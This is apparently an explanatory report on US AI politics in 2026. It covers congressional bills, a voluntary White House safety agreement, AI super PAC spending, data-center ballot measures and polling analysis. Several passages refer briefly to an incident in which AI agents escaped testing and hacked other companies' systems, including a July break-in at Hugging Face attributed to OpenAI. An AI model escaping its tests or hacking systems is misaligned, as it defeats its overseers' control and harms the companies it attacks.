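Sanders and Casar were promoting the ban by September 3, apparently before most of the warnings. The laboratories' statements gave them new evidence for it, but few of the people who issued the warnings asked for anything as sweeping. Amodei wanted a slower pace, and OpenAI wanted national safety rules. A Democrat could therefore take the warnings seriously and still reject the ban.

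On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Trahan also spoke. Bannon has no vote in Congress, but his presence suggests that not all of Trump's most committed supporters shared the president's view of AI.

By the end of the month, Mark Warner had a more conventional bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for developers. Companies would have to submit safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

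On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he wanted federal standards to deal with state laws as well. Warner said he had not spoken to a senator in either party who thought Congress could do nothing. Warner's request could not test that claim, because once Cruz objected, no other Republican had to take a position.

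### The White House agreement

The meeting Johnson had proposed took place the same day over lunch at the White House. Trump, Johnson and several Cabinet members met with technology executives including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Trump then announced what he called a "morally binding" agreement and compared it to a constitution, according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

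The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it and describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

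When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Sen. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, said on the Senate floor that he doubted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their stock price.

The agreement is the most concrete federal response to the warnings. It continued the voluntary approach of Trump's June order, but says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump had signed a document that treats frontier safety as a real responsibility, but he had not accepted any legal duty for developers.

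### After the election

The bill does not appear to have moved in the lame-duck session either, although Schatz had urged Congress to take up the issue then and Cruz had named it as the next chance for a markup. By early December the Senate was occupied with the defense bill and government funding.

The election also gave Democrats control of the Senate from January, and Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as committee chair. She had little reason to accept voluntary testing in December if she could write a stricter bill a month later. Republicans had more reason to settle, though they will still be able to filibuster a Democratic bill.

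Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic, a laboratory that favored regulation, had put the three senators' bill on hold just as they were about to propose it. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The report dates from either late July or late October. A July date would mean that Anthropic was resisting part of the bill weeks before Amodei called for restraint, while an October date would mean that the talks had recovered somewhat after the September standstill.

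### The Republicans who moved

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, a swing state, gave the clearest account of changing his mind. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He spoke before Trump's "hoax" post, so he was not knowingly defying it. Rogers had no vote in Congress and did not commit to a particular bill, so there is no legislative record for judging whether he kept his word.

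Sen. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems, which companies, not the government, would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he planned to seek unanimous consent for it on September 16. Kennedy had not cosponsored Josh Hawley's evaluation bill by June, so he may be a new Republican supporter of frontier regulation. But he chose one of the least intrusive options, and he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely to pass in the lame-duck session.

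Thom Tillis is perhaps the most surprising case. In July 2025 he was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. On September 15, 2026, he disputed Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax and suggested that companies write their own standards, some of which Congress could then put into law. Two weeks later, after the White House meeting, he still wanted industry to go first, and he proposed a form of certification. Tillis is retiring, so he had less to fear from Trump than a senator seeking reelection, and his earlier vote is compatible with preferring national standards.

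Hawley was more forceful, but his position had changed less. In a Washington Post article on September 29, he again called for mandatory testing before release, which he had supported for a year. In the House, Rep. Russell Fry of South Carolina and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that planned to start work on a federal framework. The caucus is a sign of attention to the issue, but not evidence of which duties Fry would accept.

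### Did the president's cue close the split?

The September warnings brought a few more Republicans into an existing argument within the party about AI. Hawley and Cruz had been on different sides well before then. Republican senators disagreed openly in September, and some were willing to contradict Trump, but none of the senators named here is known to have switched from opposing mandatory testing to supporting it.

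Alternatively, a split may have been opening until Trump's posts closed it. The Danish research by Bisgaard and Slothuus makes this plausible, but the timing fits less well. Johnson had rejected an emergency moratorium before the "hoax" post, and Tillis, Thune and Hawley all publicly took the danger seriously after it.

Trump could still have discouraged Republicans from acting. Basu points out that any meaningful regulation would have to survive Trump's veto. A Republican who privately favored mandatory testing would therefore have risked a quarrel with the president for a bill that might never become law. This would explain why sympathetic statements led to so little legislation, but not the whole impasse. Democrats were also asking for more than Thune would offer, and some may have expected better terms after the election.

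It is also unclear how firm Trump's position was. Thune had spoken with him privately around the time of the warnings and thought he was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune believed Trump was reacting partly to public "paranoia and noise" and preferred that companies secure their own systems. By the end of September, a Republican who wanted to follow the president could cite either his post against regulation or the agreement he had signed, which supported eventually writing some safety commitments into law.

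## Industry lobbies and the November 2026 elections

In mid-September 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies called for restraint within days of one another, and the industry briefly seemed to agree on regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement over the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating. OpenAI was the bill's strongest supporter. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who thought the talks might end with companies policing themselves.

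### The companies before and after July

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Its support for the Senate bill is consistent with that position, since the bill would have overridden state laws.

However, the version that Reuters described in September also contained a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. OpenAI had opposed a comparable standard of care in California, so accepting one from Congress would have been a concession. It is unclear whether OpenAI made that concession, because the senators had not published a text and Thune was describing a milder bill by September 23.

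Anthropic, which had endorsed California's milder SB 53, had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

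A month after Anthropic worried that the Senate talks were too soft on companies, its own draft drew a similar complaint. That worry and the draft are compatible if Anthropic wants companies to disclose a lot but officials to have little discretion to stop a release. Punchbowl's account of Anthropic's objections to the Senate bill supports this reading.

Google and Meta, which had also opposed SB 1047, are harder to classify. Google's leadership joined the September calls for restraint, but the company had been seeking exemptions from state chatbot bills. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended the White House lunch on September 29, which ended in a voluntary agreement. Neither company appears to have endorsed any legal duty on frontier developers that it had opposed before July.

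The incidents probably brought OpenAI and Anthropic closer on whether Congress should act soon, but not on what it should pass. Some venture capitalists moved further from both companies because they suspected the laboratories of using the warnings to win rules that favored themselves. The laboratories and venture capitalists were not fully divided, however, since OpenAI's president and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were funding the same political network.

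### Two networks, each with an arm for each party

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is another backer, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

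Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months after Leading the Future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (KERA News, 2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. It is therefore too simple to say that Anthropic paid for Public First's advertising, though a large gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

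Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Leading the Future's are American Mission and Think Big. The networks follow the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. This arrangement makes sense only if the donors think neither party's position on AI is fixed. If Republicans were certain to oppose safety rules and Democrats certain to support them, each network could fund just one party.

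The networks' policies overlap more than their advertising suggests. A news article posted by Congressman Lieu's office reports that both support some guardrails, including protections for children online. It also quotes Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and speaks for Public First, as saying that employees of OpenAI and Google had donated to Public First Action. Outsiders cannot check this because the nonprofit does not publish its donors. If it is true, some of the industry's disagreement is within companies.

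Voters often could not have known that an advertisement was connected to AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won his primary. Such a win may gain the network a grateful member of Congress, but it is not evidence that voters want light regulation.

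### New York's 12th District

The networks spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was going to nominate a supporter of regulation either way, and the result was less of a victory for Leading the Future than it first appeared. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who found it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate. The observer thought the network knew it was not responsible for the result.

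Before the vote, Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence on regulation, but that the winning side could use the result to warn anyone considering a position on AI. The warning would have been clearer if Bores had lost to someone who opposed the RAISE Act. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", although a defeated candidate has reason to look for something positive in the result.

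That month, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican legislator whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate while criticizing AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. He planned to keep working on AI policy there. This is one race in one state, but it shows that a Republican could defy both the White House and the AI lobby on this issue and still win.

Both races took place before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The industry had already divided into two camps by then, so the summer's incidents cannot explain the division. It had also spent more on one primary than either network would spend on any race in the autumn.

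### How much did AI companies spend?

Published figures range from $7.4 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. The largest, from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines AI with cryptocurrency. Some others cover only one network or one stage of the election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, gives a figure for the last days of the campaign.

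| Published figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $23.5 million | Leading the Future alone, to late June | KERA News |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election, to October 26 | Bot Mutiny |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, whole general election | Stan |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle | Stan |
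| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The figures are reasonably consistent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts cryptocurrency spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Spending in the primaries and Leading the Future's general election spending account for roughly $61 million of that. Public First's autumn spending and several smaller AI groups presumably make up most of the rest.

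Estimates of spending on the New York primary also differ. Stan's two figures add up to about $23 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million. On either count, the race accounted for more than a quarter of all AI super PAC spending.

Leading the Future began with about $100 million, according to WIRED, and had just over $20 million left after the election. The difference does not show how much it spent on congressional races, because it also supported a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The Intercept reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

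Counting AI and cryptocurrency groups together produces misleading headlines about AI. White found that candidates backed by either industry's groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But most of the money on the losing side went to one race, in which cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, out of the Senate. Brown won, but his victory is weak evidence about AI lobbying.

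### The general election

Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. Estimates of AI groups' spending on her range from nearly $4.1 million (White) to $4.8 million (Stan). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $4.5 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

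AI groups also backed losing candidates in other Senate races, though with much smaller sums. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, supported Republicans in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Mike Rogers, the Michigan candidate, was one of the few prominent Republicans to say that a warning had changed his mind, and he will not have a vote in the Senate.

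| Race | Main AI spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, Public First | Marques lost in November |
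| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in November, Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |

Every Republican in the table lost, whichever AI group had supported or opposed them. Public First opposed a Republican who lost in Colorado and supported one who lost in Alabama. In a Fortune tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network also lost. In a year when Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, a candidate's party explains the results better than their AI donors' policies do.

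Public First nonetheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is a fair description of South Carolina, but it leaves out the network's own losses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White expected the industries to present their results more favorably by citing win rates, and Fairshake soon claimed victories in 86 of 93 races. Such rates mostly reflect spending on candidates who were certain to win, and White found that AI super PACs also spent this way. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

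This caution may be the clearest change in the industry's political behavior after the summer. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI systems that might take their jobs or "maybe kill us all". Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, so it held back by choice. Claypool's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because super PACs can get more influence per dollar in a primary for a safe seat.

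### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centers than on AI safety. Forty-one local ballot measures on November 3 concerned data centers, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 40 results in favor of limits. (Reason's early count was 39.) The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones.

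More than half the data center ballot measures were in Ohio and another seven were in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Several Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Places with a ballot measure are unlikely to be typical, because someone there had to be angry enough to propose one. Still, 71 percent of Ohioans polled in October favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

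Data centers also featured in statewide campaigns. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on them won governorships long held by Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Jon Husted, called him "the face of data centers". Husted had co-written one of the bipartisan bills on companion chatbots, so his defeat removes a Republican from the coalition addressing that narrower harm.

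Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek. That is nearly twice what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole cycle. President Trump supported data centers, writing in August that communities should reject them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

### Incidents or electricity bills?

AI was clearly an election issue, but the exit polls cannot easily show which part of it mattered. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, write that more than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the answer as being about AI data centers. If that is right, the answer does not measure concern about frontier safety. Even if it covered AI more broadly, voters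 worried about rogue agents would have given the same answer as voters worried about electricity bills.

Concern about AI was already substantial before July, which suggests that the summer's incidents did not make it an issue. Data centers were prominent in the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Fortune (2025) reported then that Josh Hawley and some other Republicans were worried about rising electricity rates. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data center in their own community.

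Opposition to data centers continued to grow. PBS News reports that it rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer, a period that overlaps with the break-in. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found 63 percent opposed to one in or near their community, up 21 points since Emerson first asked. The incidents may have contributed to the later part of this increase, but the polls cannot separate their effect from that of electricity prices, construction or the advertising campaign.

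Voters' reasons seem to be about costs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity prices, local control and the pace of building. Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?*, a poll of likely voters, found that concern about data centers was strongest among people worried about costs and control. In this context, "control" probably means control over what companies build nearby, though it could also include control over AI that escapes its developers.

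In Congress, Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. It failed to pass. Republicans had chosen this electricity bill to limit the electoral damage from AI, and they did not advance the frontier safety bills.

Even data centers may have decided few votes. Only 3 percent of voters in an October NBC News poll called them the country's most important issue, and Reason reports that Democrats who emphasized them in ads tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that most Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set the parties' nominees apart. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republicans.

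Advocates had an interest in a stronger conclusion. Climate Power, an environmental group, publicized an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage measures which party voters trust on the issue, and many who trusted Democrats would have supported them anyway.

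Data centers now divide the parties in Congress more clearly than AI safety does, at least by Newsweek's measure. The magazine used votes and public statements to rate every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. These close averages seem to conflict with the wide gap NOTUS found in June. A likely reason is that NOTUS classified only members with a discernible position, whereas Newsweek scored all of them, and members who have said little about safety could pull both parties' averages toward the middle.

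Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. But NOTUS had classified nearly 70 percent of Republicans as positive about AI, so most defeated Republicans would have been boosters even if voters had ignored AI.

On balance, AI became a useful campaign issue because of electricity prices and local construction, and the incidents were secondary. In the spring, hardly anyone in Washington had expected it to become one. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6 percent put AI and data centers among voters' top three concerns, compared with 93 percent for inflation.

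### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats began turning this general discontent into proposals for frontier regulation within weeks of the election. On November 19, Lori Trahan revised her bill, and Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The government could impose civil penalties and use emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt rules stricter than this federal minimum.

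*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, is some of the best evidence that the July break-in affected a proposal, or at least the argument for it. Jacobs complained that AI developers are left to regulate themselves even though their models "hack other companies' systems" after escaping from tests. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings.

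Maloy mentioned neither. She wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" and stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards. Her support is significant because she had not sponsored the summer's main House frontier bills, and many Republicans wanted Congress to override state laws. But her stated reasons resemble those of the Utah legislators who resisted the White House in the spring, months before the break-in. The incident may have changed her position, or she may have supported the bill because it protected Utah's right to legislate.

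The three members had published an outline and were still seeking advice on the text, so Maloy had not yet committed to particular penalties or audits. With the session nearly over, it was more realistic to introduce the bill in the new Congress. The number of Republicans who join her then will show whether a federal floor can attract more of them than Trahan's bill might lose.

### The dispute over a select committee

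Senate Democrats were also arguing about who should write the rules. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that they were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. The argument became part of the contest for majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer of New York.

On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for their plans. In the letter, published by his office (2026), he proposed a Senate select committee on AI. He also wanted outside evaluation of models and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

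Hickenlooper's letter lists young people's job prospects, energy bills and farmers' water before the risk of a catastrophic incident, and it never mentions Hugging Face. Three days earlier, he had also combined regulation of frontier models with a demand that data centers pay for their own grid upgrades (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Combining the subjects gives frontier rules the support of voters who are angry about electricity bills. It could also make legislation harder to pass, since Republicans who might accept testing may still want to build data centers.

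Van Hollen's reply relied more on incidents. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he cited recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking, and called for mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers. He preferred a bipartisan joint committee of members from both chambers and wanted existing committees to keep overseeing the industry. This arrangement would be less threatening to the chairs of those committees, but the House would have to agree to it.

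Democrats had proposed a special committee before their election victory. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on September 29 (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Ruben Gallego had proposed one earlier that month. Republicans controlled the Senate then, so a Democratic proposal needed their cooperation. Hickenlooper wrote after his party had won, and one advantage he claimed for the committee was "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which gives Republicans less reason to join it.

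Hickok and Rotenberg, who work for an AI policy group, worry more about secrecy. They blame Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023, when he was majority leader, and want the next leader to hold public hearings. Such hearings would also force more Republican senators to take a position on rules for frontier AI, which few of them had to do in 2026.

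## Whether voters moved, by party

Most Republican voters wanted more regulation of AI months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In March 2026, 59 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The summer's incidents could therefore enlarge the majorities for regulation in both parties or make voters care more about the issue, but they could not create those majorities.

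### The same questions before and after July

Few pollsters appear to have asked the same question before and after the break-in, but Quinnipiac did. It surveyed 1,397 adults in March and another 1,202 on September 24–27, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and about two weeks after the laboratory employees' warnings. In the September results, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in the March results, which have the same title. The surveys have margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain a change of less than about 5 points.

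In April 2025, only 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, so the big increase came in the year before the break-in.

Opposition to data centers did grow between the two surveys. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72 percent of respondents opposed one in their community in September, up from 65 percent in March. The 7-point rise is large enough to count as a shift, but it concerns the subject least connected to rogue AI agents.

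These are national totals, which could have stayed near 55 percent even if Democrats had become more worried since March and Republicans less so. In March, 59 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans expected more harm than good, a gap of only 7 points.

Quinnipiac also asked new questions in September. It found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Another question found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow development and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. A CBS News poll published a week earlier, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's March release has no comparable figures, so it is unclear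 whether the incidents raised any of these numbers.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to hurt humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. The break-in was an example of the danger from autonomous agents.

Polls from just before the disclosure already showed agreement between the parties. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 percent of all respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. On July 20, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reported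 strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency.

Comparing such results with later ones can't reliably show whether opinion changed, because different pollsters asked these questions in different words. In October, for example, MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but the word "bipartisan" may itself have attracted support.

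### The party gap in September

In a September 24–28 survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries.

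Another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16 whether they put safety or innovation first. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful figures by party, because the center asked the same questions twice and published the size of each party group. The second survey ended on July 19, so almost all respondents answered before the break-in was widely known.

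| Statement | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
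| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The partisan gap ranges from 7 to 29 points and seems to depend more on the wording of the question than on the date. Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question in the same month, but their gaps differed by 5 points, likely in part because Annenberg counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it and offered "about the right amount" as an answer. The difference between Quinnipiac's 29 points in March and Labow's 22 points in September is therefore not good evidence that the parties converged.

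### How large a change must be

The Annenberg surveys make it possible to work out how far the party gap must move before the change means anything. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the standard error is

SE = √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The design effect, *d*, allows for the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. Annenberg reports a value of 1.67 for its summer survey, and this calculation assumes the same value for both surveys and both parties. In the spring, 53 percent of 510 Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The standard error is √(1.67 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 510), or about 2.9 points.

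The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. For a change in the gap, the same formula applies to four groups. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error.

| | February–March | June–July | Change | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats saying "too little" | 77% of 654 (SE 2.1) | 80% of 643 (SE 2.0) | +3 | ±5.8 |
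| Republicans saying "too little" | 53% of 510 (SE 2.9) | 58% of 515 (SE 2.8) | +5 | ±7.9 |
| Party gap | 24 points (SE 3.6) | 22 points (SE 3.5) | −2 | ±9.7 |

The gap between the parties narrowed by 2 points, but the margin of error on that change is nearly 10 points, so the true change could be anything from a narrowing of about 12 points to a widening of about 8. The 5-point increase among Republicans is also smaller than the 8 points needed for statistical significance.

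This calculation is somewhat too strict because it treats the two surveys as separate samples, when 1,241 people answered both and a person's answers tend to be similar each time. For the full sample, Annenberg's comparison of each person's two answers reduces the margin by about a fifth. If the same were true within each party, a change of about 8 points in the gap would be enough.

Most polls are less precise than that. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) supplies margins for subgroups only on request. If Democrats and Republicans each make up about 30 percent of its samples, the gap between them would have to move by roughly 12 points between March and September to exceed sampling error. To detect a 5-point change reliably, a pollster like Annenberg would need around 5,000 respondents in each survey if it drew a new sample each time. An incident could therefore move a meaningful number of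 voters without ordinary polls showing it.

However, Republican voters can shift measurably. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to a local data center rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats, and both increases exceed their margins of error. The gap narrowed only from 18 to 15 points because both parties moved in the same direction by similar amounts. This could happen if voters in both parties were reacting to higher electricity bills.

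### Two longer trends

Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 American adults a day how much they agree with a statement supporting further development of AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) covers 8,551 people up to May 31, 2026, and scores their answers from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to a still positive 0.46 in the last 30.

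Jones estimates that support rose until about April 18, 2025 (with a standard error of 19 days), then fell by almost one scale point a year. The estimated peak came more than a year before the break-in. Jones calls this analysis speculative, and the fitted lines explain only about a quarter of the daily variation.

Republican support for AI development has exceeded Democratic support since December 2024, the month after Trump's election. Jones suggests that supporters of the party in power may see more to gain from a new technology, but also mentions AI's commercialization and Elon Musk's growing association with AI. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that the parties' voters were moving apart on AI at least a year and a half before the summer of 2026.

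YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found a similar divergence. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end the human race. By 2026, the liberal share had risen to 61 percent, while the conservative share was 44 percent.

Three years of warnings about AI catastrophe coincided with much more worry among liberals and almost no increase among conservatives, which doesn't fit the expectation that such warnings would unite the public. But YouGov sorted people by ideology rather than party, and two polls taken three years apart cannot show whether the liberal increase came before or after July.

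Neither trend means that Republican voters oppose regulation. Someone can support the development of AI, doubt that it will end humanity and still want the government to test it.

### Perceived risk and ideology

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that ideology predicted very little. In December 2025, a survey company asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, whether AI requires regulation. Respondents then compared pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether rules were national or international. Each proposal's features were chosen at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

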